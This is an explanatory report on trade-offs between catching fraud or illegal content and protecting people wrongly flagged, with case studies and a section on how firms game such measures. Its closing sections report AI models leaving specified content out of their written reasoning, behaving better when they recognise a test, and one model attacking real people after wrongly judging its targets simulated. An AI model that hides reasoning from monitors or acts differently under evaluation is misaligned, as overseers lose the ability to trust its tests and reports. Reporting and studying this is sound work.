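Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with *Smart Check*, a model for welfare applications. Caseworkers already chose which applications to investigate. Amsterdam hoped the model would choose better, so that the city could investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat applicants more equally. It planned to use the model only to select applications, and leave people to investigate them and decide who received benefits.

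The designers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, an interpretable model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor. It used 15 factors, including an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's background. The city consulted outside experts and a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. It spent roughly half a million euros on the project.

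The model did not use nationality, but when the team tested it, it wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. Other factors can carry some of the same information as nationality, and the model had learned from past investigations, which reflected caseworkers' choices about whom to investigate.

The team tried to correct this by *reweighting* the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose that the data contain 600 Dutch applicants, of whom 240 had problems with their claims, and 400 applicants of other nationalities, of whom 240 also did. The rates are 40% and 60%, and the overall rate is 48%. A common method multiplies each group's cases like this:

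| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, problem found | 240 | 1.20 | 288 |
| Dutch, no problem | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |
| Other, problem found | 240 | 0.80 | 192 |
| Other, no problem | 160 | 1.30 | 208 |

Both groups now have a rate of 48%, so the model is less likely to associate a migration background with risk. These numbers are invented, and Amsterdam's calculation may have differed. The method also gives a Dutch applicant's problem 1.5 times the weight of anyone else's. If the new applicants differ from the old cases, it can overcorrect.

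After reweighting, the model looked much fairer on past data, and the city tried it on real applications for three months in 2023. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw later examined the results. The bias had returned in a different direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was not clearly better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

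The city ended Smart Check, which was meant to serve both mandates but served neither. The council of benefit recipients had opposed the project from early on, arguing that the city should not treat people who ask for help as suspects. Once the pilot failed to reduce investigations, officials had little to say in response to that objection.

The trial covered only three months of applications, so it does not show that every welfare model will fail, and better models or data might produce better results. Ending the trial did not remove bias, because caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, and their past choices had shaped the training data. But unlike the Dutch tax authority, the city discovered the problem before it relied on the model. A test on past data alone would have missed the problem.

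### Britain's benefit-fraud models

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP has reported that the model is about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection, but that figure doesn't show how often the model's flags are correct. If 10% of all requests were fraudulent, for example, the model would still be wrong about seven of every ten people it flagged.

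An internal fairness analysis from February 2024, which the Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected for review. It did not cover race, sex or religion. The department saw no immediate cause for concern about discrimination, partly because a person always makes the final decision. But the reviewer decides only what happens after the flag. If the model sends too many disabled people for review, they wait longer for an urgent payment even if the reviewer clears every one of them.

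A second DWP system selects housing-benefit claims for review. About two-thirds of the claims it flagged as higher-risk over three years were correct, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by the Guardian in 2024. More than 200,000 people were reviewed unnecessarily. The system performed only about half as well as an earlier trial had suggested, though it was probably still much better than choosing claims at random, and a review is less serious than a demand for repayment.

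A 2025 Act lets the DWP require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above £16,000. The holder may still qualify, for instance if the money is compensation that the benefit rules ignore. The bank identifies the account, but the DWP has to find out whether there is an explanation.

### Who pays for a wrong flag?

The consequences of a wrong flag, and the chance to correct it, depend more on what happens next than on the kind of model:

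| What follows the flag | Who bears a mistake | How that person can challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| A bank files a suspicion report | The customer, if police investigate, and the investigators who lose time | Usually can't, because the report is secret |
| A bank closes or refuses an account | The customer, who may be unable to receive wages or pay rent | Complaint to the bank and then the Financial Ombudsman (UK); explanation and challenge from July 2027 (EU) |
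| An agency checks a benefit claim | The claimant, who must find documents and may wait for money | Usually only by appealing the decision that follows |
| An agency stops a benefit or demands repayment | The claimant, who loses income or goes into debt | Reconsideration and then a tribunal (UK); a hearing before welfare payments stop (US) |

Benefit claimants can't switch to another welfare system the way an annoyed customer can switch banks. Reviewing correct housing-benefit claims cost the DWP about £4.4 million in staff time, or roughly £22 per person. If each successful review saved £1,000, the department would save more than it spent as long as more than about 2% of the claims it reviewed were wrong. Like the platform's break-even point, that figure excludes the harm to people flagged by mistake.

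The right to appeal also helps less when someone has no money while they wait. A parent who must repay €20,000 before a court hears the case can lose their home even if they eventually win. An agency can avoid much of this harm, without weakening its detector, by continuing payments and suspending debt collection until a person has examined the evidence, but it will lose some money to people who are committing fraud. A bank that suspects a payment is part of a scam has less freedom to wait, because the money may be impossible to recover once it has gone.

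## How should a developer choose when both mandates apply?

A developer whose system falls under both mandates can work through six steps. The first is to check that both duties apply and allow balancing, because otherwise weighing them is wasted effort. The second is to look for a better classifier, which may spare people whom any threshold on the old one would harm. After those two steps, the developer can decide what each flag should lead to, set the thresholds and keep checking them. The last step is to ask the regulators about any rules that no design can satisfy together.

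### Step 1: Read which duty gives way

An exemption can remove a conflict altogether, but many exemptions are narrow. The European Union's *Annex III*, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Systems on the list have to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), similar detectors can end up on different sides of the line:

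| What the system looks for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forged payslips in loan applications | No | Fraud detection is its main purpose |
| Money laundering | Usually not | The fraud exception doesn't cover it, but it normally doesn't assess creditworthiness either |
| Fraud, as one feature of a system that prices health insurance | Yes | The entry on insurance has no fraud exception |
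| Fraud in benefit claims | Yes | A flag can delay or stop a benefit |

A bank's tool for spotting forged payslips falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, even if the loan officer uses its results when judging whether the applicant can repay. The rules do cover a similar tool for housing-benefit claims, even if a case handler takes over every flagged claim. The Commission reasons that the flag itself exposes the claimant to further checks, delay or suspension. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which the Act doesn't cover, was more reassured by having a person make the final decision.

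The Act can exempt preparatory work, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that this exemption is never available for systems that profile people, as most fraud-scoring models do. A benefit agency therefore usually can't claim it by arguing that flagging is only preparatory. If suppliers market a general-purpose language model for almost any use, a line in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses won't be enough to avoid the high-risk classification. The guidelines are a draft, on which the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026, and they will not bind the courts, so a developer shouldn't base a product on a borderline reading.

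Being exempt from one law also doesn't exempt a system from others. The bank's payslip checker still has to comply with the GDPR, including its limits on fully automated decisions.

Safeguards have exemptions too. *Article 86, EU AI Act* (2024) gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI, except where EU or national law restricts that right. A ban on tipping off suspects could be such a restriction.

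If no exemption applies, the developer should look at how strictly each law words its duty. Some limits are absolute. A British bank can't reveal a suspicion report to a customer under investigation, even if a full explanation would help the customer. Other duties require a result. EU copyright law requires this for protecting lawful uploads but requires only best efforts to block unlawful ones, so a developer who can't fully do both should give up some blocking first. Duties to take "proportionate" measures or "have particular regard" to something leave the most room for choice.

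The developer first treats the absolute limits and required results as constraints, then looks for the best balance among the designs that satisfy them. This order helps with design, but it isn't a general rule of law. A strict duty in one statute doesn't automatically override a looser one in another, and a developer needs legal advice where the statutes don't specify which duty prevails.

### Step 2: Look for a system that removes the conflict

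The developer should first find out whether anyone's interests have to give way. It can compare its current system's recall with that of competing systems at the current false positive rate, on a sample that resembles real traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework, also suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. A new classifier might make fewer mistakes overall but more on posts in one dialect, which would shift part of the conflict onto the people who speak it.

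Companies that buy AI systems should weigh these trade-offs before signing a contract. *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, written mostly before March 2023 by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tells buyers to evaluate a supplier's trade-offs independently and to choose a different product if they can't tell whether the supplier's would comply. In the ICO's example, a tool scores job candidates well but needs a lot of information about each one. An employer that can't justify collecting that much should ask the supplier to change the tool or find another supplier. The same caution applies to a fraud detector that reads customers' private messages, which leads to fewer wrong flags but reduces their privacy.

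A developer can resolve some conflicts by changing the order of work. Evite and colleagues note that calculating exact Shapley values, the basis of the SHAP explanations that banks use, can take too long for real-time fraud detection. A bank could decide on each payment first and prepare an explanation only for those it stops. On the platform with 10 million items a day, explaining only the flags from the strict setting would require about 10,800 explanations a day instead of 10 million.

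A developer also doesn't have to consider every technique. The ICO expects companies to consider those that need only a "proportionate level of investment and effort", so a small forum doesn't have to buy the system that a global video service uses.

### Step 3: Match the action to the evidence

If a trade-off remains, the developer can reduce its cost by treating strong and weak flags differently. Suppose that the platform adds a second, much higher threshold to its strict setting. Above the new threshold, the classifier has 60% recall and a false positive rate of 0.001%. The two thresholds divide the day's posts into three bands:

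| Score | Illegal posts | Lawful posts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 600 | 100 | Software removes the post |
| Middle | 200 | 9,899 | A person decides |
| Lowest | 200 | About 9,989,000 | The post stays up |

Reviewers examine the 10,099 flags in the middle band. If they confirm 90% of the flags on illegal posts and reject 95% of those on lawful ones, they remove 180 illegal posts and 495 lawful ones. Including the automatic removals, the totals are 780 illegal posts and 595 lawful ones. Without review, the strict setting would remove 800 illegal posts and 9,999 lawful ones.

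If the platform instead had the same reviewers check every flag, including the highest-scoring ones, it would remove 720 illegal posts and 500 lawful ones. Automatic action therefore removes 60 illegal posts that reviewers would have let through, and 95 lawful posts that they would have saved. It also removes the most obvious illegal posts immediately. But it saves little labour. At 360 flags a day for each reviewer, the platform needs 28 reviewers with automatic action and 30 without it.

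Automatic action makes the reviewers' job harder in one respect. With the obvious cases gone, a reviewer finds about seven illegal posts a day instead of 27, and people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. The assumed 90% may therefore be too optimistic. The results for other levels of accuracy are:

| Illegal posts that reviewers confirm | Lawful posts that reviewers clear | Correct removals | Wrong removals |
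|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 780 | 199 |
| 90% | 95% | 780 | 595 |
| 90% | 80% | 780 | 2,080 |
| 60% | 95% | 720 | 595 |
| 100% | 0% (they approve every flag) | 800 | 9,999 |

Reviewers' ability to recognise lawful posts matters most here, because the middle band has about 50 lawful posts for every illegal one. A change of one percentage point in accuracy on lawful posts affects 99 posts a day, compared with two for the same change on illegal posts. The platform should therefore spend much of reviewers' training time on lawful posts that look illegal.

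Even with the original figures, 73% of the posts that reviewers remove are lawful, so one reviewer's approval is weak evidence for something as serious as a permanent ban. Having a second reviewer check the 675 posts that the first decided to remove would take about two more people. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the platform ends up with 762 correct removals and 125 wrong ones. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both reviewers will often misjudge the same misleading posts.

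One flag can also lead to several actions, each with its own standard of evidence. A platform that suspects a new child-abuse image could hide it immediately, have a person confirm it before reporting it to the authorities, and ban the user only after a further check. Hiding a real abuse image limits the harm to the child straight away, while a family whose photograph was flagged by mistake loses access to it for a few hours but avoids a police investigation. The law sometimes dictates some of these steps. The EU, for example, requires a person to confirm suspected new images before a company reports them.

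Milder measures also help while a flag waits for review. The platform could keep posts in the middle band out of recommendations until a reviewer has looked at them. Nearly 9,900 lawful posts a day would lose some of their audience for a while, but most would then return to normal. A bank can also hold a suspicious payment for an hour while it calls the customer.

Some reversible steps still do lasting damage. A held payment can make a house purchase fall through, and a claimant whose benefit stops for three weeks may be unable to pay the rent. A developer should therefore set a time limit for each temporary measure and decide what happens when it runs out. Otherwise a growing backlog can turn a short delay into a long one, even though nobody has decided that the evidence justifies it.

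### Step 4: Fix the operating point and record who approved it

The ICO says that companies can't delegate these issues to data scientists or engineers, and that senior managers are accountable for them too. It wants clear criteria for the final decision and an independent approval process. Independence matters because a team with a target for catching fraud has a reason to accept more wrong flags, while a team that handles complaints has a reason to want fewer.

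Auditors using the ICO's *Governance and accountability in AI*, part of its audit toolkit, look for evidence that senior management saw the risks and signed them off. Naming one person who approved the thresholds goes slightly further, because it gives that person a reason to understand the numbers. Members of a large committee might leave that to one another.

The record should explain how the company assessed the trade-off, which technical options it rejected, and why it settled on this balance. The platform in the example could write that, compared with removing everything the strict setting flags, its three bands leave up 20 more illegal posts and avoid about 9,400 wrongful removals each day. The company has decided that removing one more illegal post isn't worth removing about 470 lawful ones. Stating the judgement this way opens it to challenge. A regulator might accept it for insults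 but reject it for images of child abuse.

This kind of arithmetic doesn't work for some values. For example, no formula can measure how much a person loses when a stranger sees their private messages. The ICO accepts that many trade-offs can't be measured precisely, but still expects companies to justify their assumptions about what matters more.

The developer should also record who controls the threshold. The ICO lists the balance between false positives and false negatives among the decisions that may make an organisation a *controller*, the body with primary legal responsibility for how a system uses personal data. A supplier that sets the threshold for its clients could therefore take on more responsibility than it expected. A client that never asks about the threshold may learn only after a complaint that it can't defend the balance its supplier chose.

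### Step 5: Check whether the choice still holds

The figures in the record will go out of date as people's behaviour changes, sometimes in response to the system. The company should therefore decide in advance which changes will make it reconsider its choice.

Suppose flags in every band double after a terrorist attack, leaving the 28 reviewers 30 seconds for each flag instead of a minute. Without a plan, they will probably just work faster. If haste reduces the share of lawful posts they clear from 95% to 80%, wrong removals rise from 595 a day to about 4,200. The platform could avoid this by bringing in more reviewers, raising the lower threshold, or letting posts wait longer outside recommendations. Raising the threshold misses more illegal posts and longer waits inconvenience more lawful users, so someone with authority should choose between them before the emergency.

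A new classifier is another reason to reopen the decision. The ICO recommends regular reviews that take account of new techniques and the views of the people whose data the system uses. AI models can improve substantially within months, so a company that repeats its comparison only once a year could keep making mistakes that a newer system would avoid.

The ICO also tells companies to be ready to halt a system if they can't find a balance that complies with data protection law. But a bank must still look for money laundering, so it should keep its previous system available, or have enough investigators to cover the most serious risks. That way it can withdraw a faulty model without breaching its other duties.

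### Step 6: Ask the regulators together

Occasionally no design complies with both mandates. Suppose a child-safety regulator requires a website to keep proof of each user's age, and a data protection authority forbids keeping it. If the company asks them separately, each will probably confirm its own rule. The company should instead send both the same description of the system, with the same figures, and ask which design they would both accept. It might suggest that an outside firm check the documents and tell the website only whether the user is an adult.

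UK data protection law already requires a company to consult the ICO before using personal data if it finds a high risk to people's rights that it can't sufficiently reduce. The ICO belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with Ofcom and the UK's financial and competition regulators. In 2024 the forum began a pilot that gave companies joint informal advice on questions that involved more than one of these regulators.

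The European Union expects financial supervisors to enforce the AI Act for the institutions they already supervise, unless a country chooses another authority. Where they do, a bank could discuss both fraud controls and the AI Act with the same supervisor, though it would usually still need the data protection authority's view on privacy.

Regulators can interpret a statute, and sometimes decide not to enforce it, but they generally can't suspend it. Even an answer that both regulators support may not bind a court. If the mandates really do contradict each other, only a court or the legislature can resolve the conflict, though a detailed question from a company can at least help them identify it.

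The company should ask before launch, because afterwards it will already be breaking one of the rules and affecting people. If it notices a plain contradiction during the first step, it should ask then, since an answer may take months. Meanwhile, it can keep its existing system or launch a narrower version that avoids the conflict, such as one that scans only public posts.

### How the steps compare with official guidance

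The ICO's guidance supports most of this procedure and also tells companies to seek the views of the people affected or their representatives, unless they have a good reason not to, such as a security risk. A bank couldn't safely reveal the warning signs it looks for, but it could ask customers whether they would accept more delayed payments in return for better protection from scams.

The ICO also recommends explaining trade-offs to the people who review the AI's results, where appropriate. In the example, only about 2% of the flags in the middle band are correct. A moderator who doesn't know this might assume the software is usually right, when they should treat a flag as a reason to look at a post.

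The guidance is less helpful when another statute requires more detection. It treats compliance with data protection law as a minimum that companies can't trade away. Its main examples are conflicts between accuracy and collecting less data, avoiding discrimination or explaining decisions. It includes no advice on how a platform should weigh a missed abuse image against a family's lost account.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework says that analyses can show how large a trade-off is but "do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The right choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST asks only that organisations resolve the trade-off transparently and be able to justify the result. It leaves specific thresholds to human judgement. Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* adds that the framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation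 should tolerate, although it says that stopping may be the better course if significant risks emerge. NIST is now revising the framework.

A platform could therefore follow both documents faithfully and still choose the strict setting, the loose setting or the three bands. Kyrychenko and colleagues found a similar gap in their wider review of AI rules. The rules set out the structure of a risk assessment in detail but give too little practical guidance on carrying one out. Official guidance can expose a company that never considered the trade-off, but it is much less useful to one that has considered it and wants to know whether 470 lawful posts are too many.

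### Should a company be making this choice at all?

The procedure leaves the platform's managers to decide how many lawful posts the public should lose for each illegal one removed, though nobody elected them and the users whose posts they wrongly remove can't vote them out. The managers also have their own interests, and a company penalized heavily for misses and lightly for wrong flags will tend to find good reasons to flag more. A carefully written record could make a self-interested choice look more legitimate than it is.

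A company can't avoid choosing a balance between effectiveness and safeguards. Every classifier that produces scores needs a threshold before anyone can act on them, and a developer who keeps the supplier's default has accepted the supplier's balance. Legislatures also deliberately leave some of these decisions to companies. A duty to take "proportionate" measures requires someone to work out what is proportionate for each service, and a number written into a statute could be obsolete within a year.

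These replies show that companies have to make some of the decisions, but not that companies should decide how much a wrongful removal matters. A regulator could decide that and leave the engineering to the platform. Suppose it ruled that, for a certain kind of post, platforms may accept up to 100 more wrongful removals for each additional illegal post they remove. In the example, the platform could then add human review of the middle band to its automatic removals, which leads to fewer than three more wrongful removals per additional illegal post removed, but it could not remove the whole band without review, which would lead to 470 more for each further illegal post removed.

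A limit of this kind would suit services of different sizes better than a single false positive rate, because a small forum and a large video service would apply the same value judgement even if their thresholds differed. The regulator would need separate limits for different harms, and would have to say publicly how many innocent people it is willing to see wrongly flagged. Politicians and regulators may prefer not to say this, which could be one reason the decision so often falls to companies.

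Public control doesn't guarantee a better balance. The Dutch tax authority, a public body, pursued innocent parents. Whoever makes the choice, people need to be able to see and contest it. Until regulators set limits, a company can publish how many wrongful removals it accepts for each additional fraudster it catches. A fraudster would learn little from that figure if the company kept its threshold and warning signs private.

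## How can a firm seem to meet both mandates without doing so?

A company that publishes its error rates has a reason to make them look good. It can do this by improving its system or by changing what it counts. *Gaming* means improving the measured result of a mandate without improving what the mandate is for, or while doing hidden harm to the other mandate. It doesn't require a false statement. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), reports a side effect of a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Many practices stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead, which a voter brought up with the British prime minister, Tony Blair, in 2005.

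### Why effort goes to whatever is measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of their examples, a teacher paid by test results may drill pupils in basic skills and neglect creative thinking. The same reasoning applies to a platform whose regulator can measure recall but not wrongful removals.

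Suppose the platform's staff spend *x* hours a day finding illegal posts and *y* hours avoiding wrongful removals. The cost, C(*x* + *y*), depends only on the total. The regulator rewards detection work at a rate of *a* per hour, perhaps through lower fines. The platform then chooses *x* and *y* to maximise:

*ax* − C(*x* + *y*)

Moving an hour from *y* to *x* leaves the cost unchanged and earns *a*. If *a* is above zero, the platform therefore keeps moving hours until *y* is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people do some work without any reward. If C is (*x* + *y* − 100)² / 2, for instance, the platform willingly does 100 hours a day unrewarded and doesn't mind how it divides them:

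| Reward per hour of detection work | Hours finding illegal posts | Hours avoiding wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 (or any other split the regulator asks for) |
| 1 | 101 | 0 |
| 20 | 120 | 0 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer should pay a fixed wage, because even a tiny reward for the measured task ends all work on the unmeasured one.

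Real tasks rarely compete so directly. Let *k* be the hours of care that the platform drops for each extra hour of detection work. If the regulator measures detection perfectly, the best reward is:

*a* = value of an hour of detection − *k* × value of an hour of care

If those hours are worth £100 and £80 to the public and *k* is a half, the best reward is £60. If *k* is 1.25, the best reward is zero. Some work, such as collecting better training data, helps with both tasks, and *k* can then be negative. If *k* is minus a quarter, the best reward rises to £120. A regulator should therefore push hardest for recall where the work that raises it also reduces wrong flags.

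The regulator can also measure wrongful removals, which gives the platform a reason to keep *y* above zero. Or the platform can give complaints to a separate team whose pay doesn't depend on detection. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of split, with easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. But the managers who divide the budget between the two teams would still face the regulator's reward.

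In the model, the platform can also go beyond neglect and do work that changes only the reported figure, such as manipulating accounts. If an hour of this work raises reported recall more than an hour of real detection work does, the platform earns more by manipulating the figure.

### Gaming, mistakes and permitted choices

A company with poor results on one mandate isn't necessarily gaming. It may have made a mistake, or it may have chosen a balance that the law allows:

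| | What the platform does | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted choice | Uses its strict setting and accepts lower recall | Both error rates at that setting |
| Honest error | Tests its classifier on data with far too many illegal posts | A precision figure that it wrongly believes |
| Gaming | Discovers the mistake but keeps using the test because it looks good | The same precision figure |

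The last two rows look identical from outside. Bevan and Hood make a similar point about hospitals. They distinguish "honest triers", who don't volunteer their failures but don't fiddle the data, from "reactive gamers", who share the regulator's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. A regulator that can't tell which kind it has can't interpret a report that a target has been met. Performance may really be good, it may be good only where someone measures it, the organisation may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or the figures may be false.

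### Choosing the most flattering numbers

The platform in the earlier example catches 95% of illegal posts at its loose setting, and 7.4% of its flags are correct at its strict setting. If it published those two figures together, each would be accurate, but no setting achieves both. A reader would conclude that the platform wrongly flags about 11,900 lawful posts a day to catch 950 illegal ones, when at the loose setting it wrongly flags about 100,000.

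A platform can also seem to meet both mandates by measuring them at different times. It could measure recall just after installing a new classifier and wrongful removals in a month when it had extra reviewers. English hospitals did something like this when the government measured waiting times in accident and emergency departments. Surveys by the British Medical Association found that many hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations for the measured period. A platform could also mix dates by accident if two teams ran their tests in different months and nobody noticed.

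A firm can also choose a convenient denominator. Suppose a platform's software finds 800 of the day's 1,000 illegal posts, and the platform removes those plus another 50 that users reported. It can say that its software found 94% of the posts it removed. If it ignores every user report, that figure rises to 100%, but 200 illegal posts stay up instead of 150.

In 2021 Facebook stated publicly that its systems found about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents that included an internal estimate that Facebook was removing posts responsible for only 3 to 5% of views of hate speech. The two figures are compatible because the first excludes everything Facebook missed. Facebook replied that it also reduced the reach of hateful posts without removing them, and that people should judge it by how much hate speech users saw,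 which it also published. The 97% figure was therefore selective rather than deceptive, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about how much of all hate speech Facebook found.

Ranking companies by how many child-abuse reports they send is misleading for the same reason. In 2025, Amazon's AI business sent the third most among the eight companies that NCMEC criticised, but 99.6% of its flags were wrong.

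### Reclassifying cases: ambulances and hospital beds

From 2001 the English government gave each NHS organisation a published star rating, based largely on a few key targets. Managers whose organisations did badly risked public criticism and dismissal. One target was for ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. It had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance services managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards the ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

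Some of that improvement came from changes to the records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a sharp spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Services also applied the "life-threatening" category differently. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in it and others more than 50%, which could reflect gaming, unclear rules or both.

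Hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours. Some met the target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments, which left fewer ambulances for new calls.

The most serious harm occurred in care that wasn't measured. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

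Similarly, a platform could record a restored post as a goodwill gesture instead of a mistake, and a bank could log a complaint about a frozen account as an enquiry. Such labels are sometimes right, since a platform that restores old posts after changing its rules hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But a firm would be gaming the measure if it relabelled cases to reduce its error rate.

The NHS targets probably also brought real improvements. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004, and the government's auditors found evidence that patients were more satisfied. But in 2004–05, when hospitals reported seeing 96% of patients within four hours, only 77% of surveyed patients said they had been seen that quickly. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole difference. Bevan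 and Hood cite studies in which between 7% and 33% of organisations gamed their figures, and they worry that the share grows over time because honest managers see that gaming is rewarded.

Targets can also lead organisations to hide how well they could do. If this year's result determines next year's target, a manager has a reason not to exceed it by much. Bevan and Hood quote a saying that a wise Soviet director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A platform that expected its regulator to base next year's recall target on this year's result might delay installing a better classifier, even one that also reduced wrong flags.

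### Reviews that take a second

A company can appear to meet a requirement for human review by having someone approve software's flags without examining them. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the claims for a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said the system helped it pay routine claims faster.

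At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At that speed, one person could approve a day's flags from the platform's strict setting in under four hours, whereas examining them takes 30 reviewers. The platform could then say that a person approved every removal, even though it would remove as many lawful posts as it would without review.

Fast approval is gaming when managers set a pace that makes examination impossible and still count the result as human review. It can also have innocent causes, since reviewers may hurry during a sudden surge and some flags are obvious at a glance.

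### Explanations that hide the model

*Fairwashing* means using a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could do this automatically. They first trained a black box to predict, for example, who earns more than $50,000 a year. They then had an algorithm search for short lists of rules that gave nearly the same answers but treated men and women more equally. It looked for the lists that minimised:

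(1 − β) × disagreement with the black box + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

This resembles the method Rudin describes for building interpretable models, with an added penalty for unfairness. *Unfairness* here is the difference between two groups in how often the model gives them a particular result. A higher β produces a fairer-looking explanation that usually matches the black box less well. From the lists that were no more than half as unfair as the black box, the researchers picked the one that matched it best:

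| Prediction | Gap in the black box | Gap in the explanation | How often the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (men and women) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending (by race) | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier. For every woman in the test who asked why the income model had rejected her, the algorithm could find a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among similar people.

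*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to four datasets and several kinds of black-box model. Explanations less than half as unfair as the model still matched its predictions in more than 81% of cases on the reoffending data and more than 90% on the other three datasets. The match was almost as close for people the explanations hadn't been designed for, and for other black-box models. A regulator therefore can't clear a company just because its explanation usually agrees with its model.

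These laboratory demonstrations don't show how often companies do this. A bank whose fraud detector stops more payments by customers with foreign names could use the same method to give the regulator a short list of rules that mention only amounts and times of day. Even an honest approximation can mislead, so a misleading explanation is gaming only if the company chose it because it hides the unfairness.

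A company may be able to seem compliant by giving an explanation that is true but incomplete. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have received the loan with twice the income, and omit that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. The EU Court's ruling on credit scores suggests telling applicants what change would have altered the decision, so it matters who chooses which change to mention.

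The explanations that language models give for their own decisions are also hard to rely on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on models before their release. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings by 凤凰网科技, reports that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. A moderation model could therefore reach its decision without writing down the factor that mattered, and a reviewer who read its reasons wouldn't know.

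### Behaving better during a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

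Volkswagen's engineers realised that they couldn't design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter US emissions limits and attract enough customers, according to the facts the company admitted when it pleaded guilty in 2017. They used software to make the cars appear to do both. When researchers found high emissions on the road in 2014, the company blamed technical faults, and regulators took more than a year to get an admission. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

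An AI model may recognise a test without anyone programming it to. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, 凤凰网科技 reported. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it. Anthropic examined the model's internal states in its own audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

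In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally released version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions added that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

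If a detector built on such a model behaved the same way, its test results would overstate its performance in use. It might detect a test from the share of illegal posts, which may be half in a test set but one in 10,000 on the platform. If it then became more accurate, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful posts in the test but 0.2% in ordinary use, the platform would wrongly flag about 10,000 more posts a day than expected from the test.

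Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that sorts threats for a chatbot company could similarly dismiss a real threat as part of an exercise.

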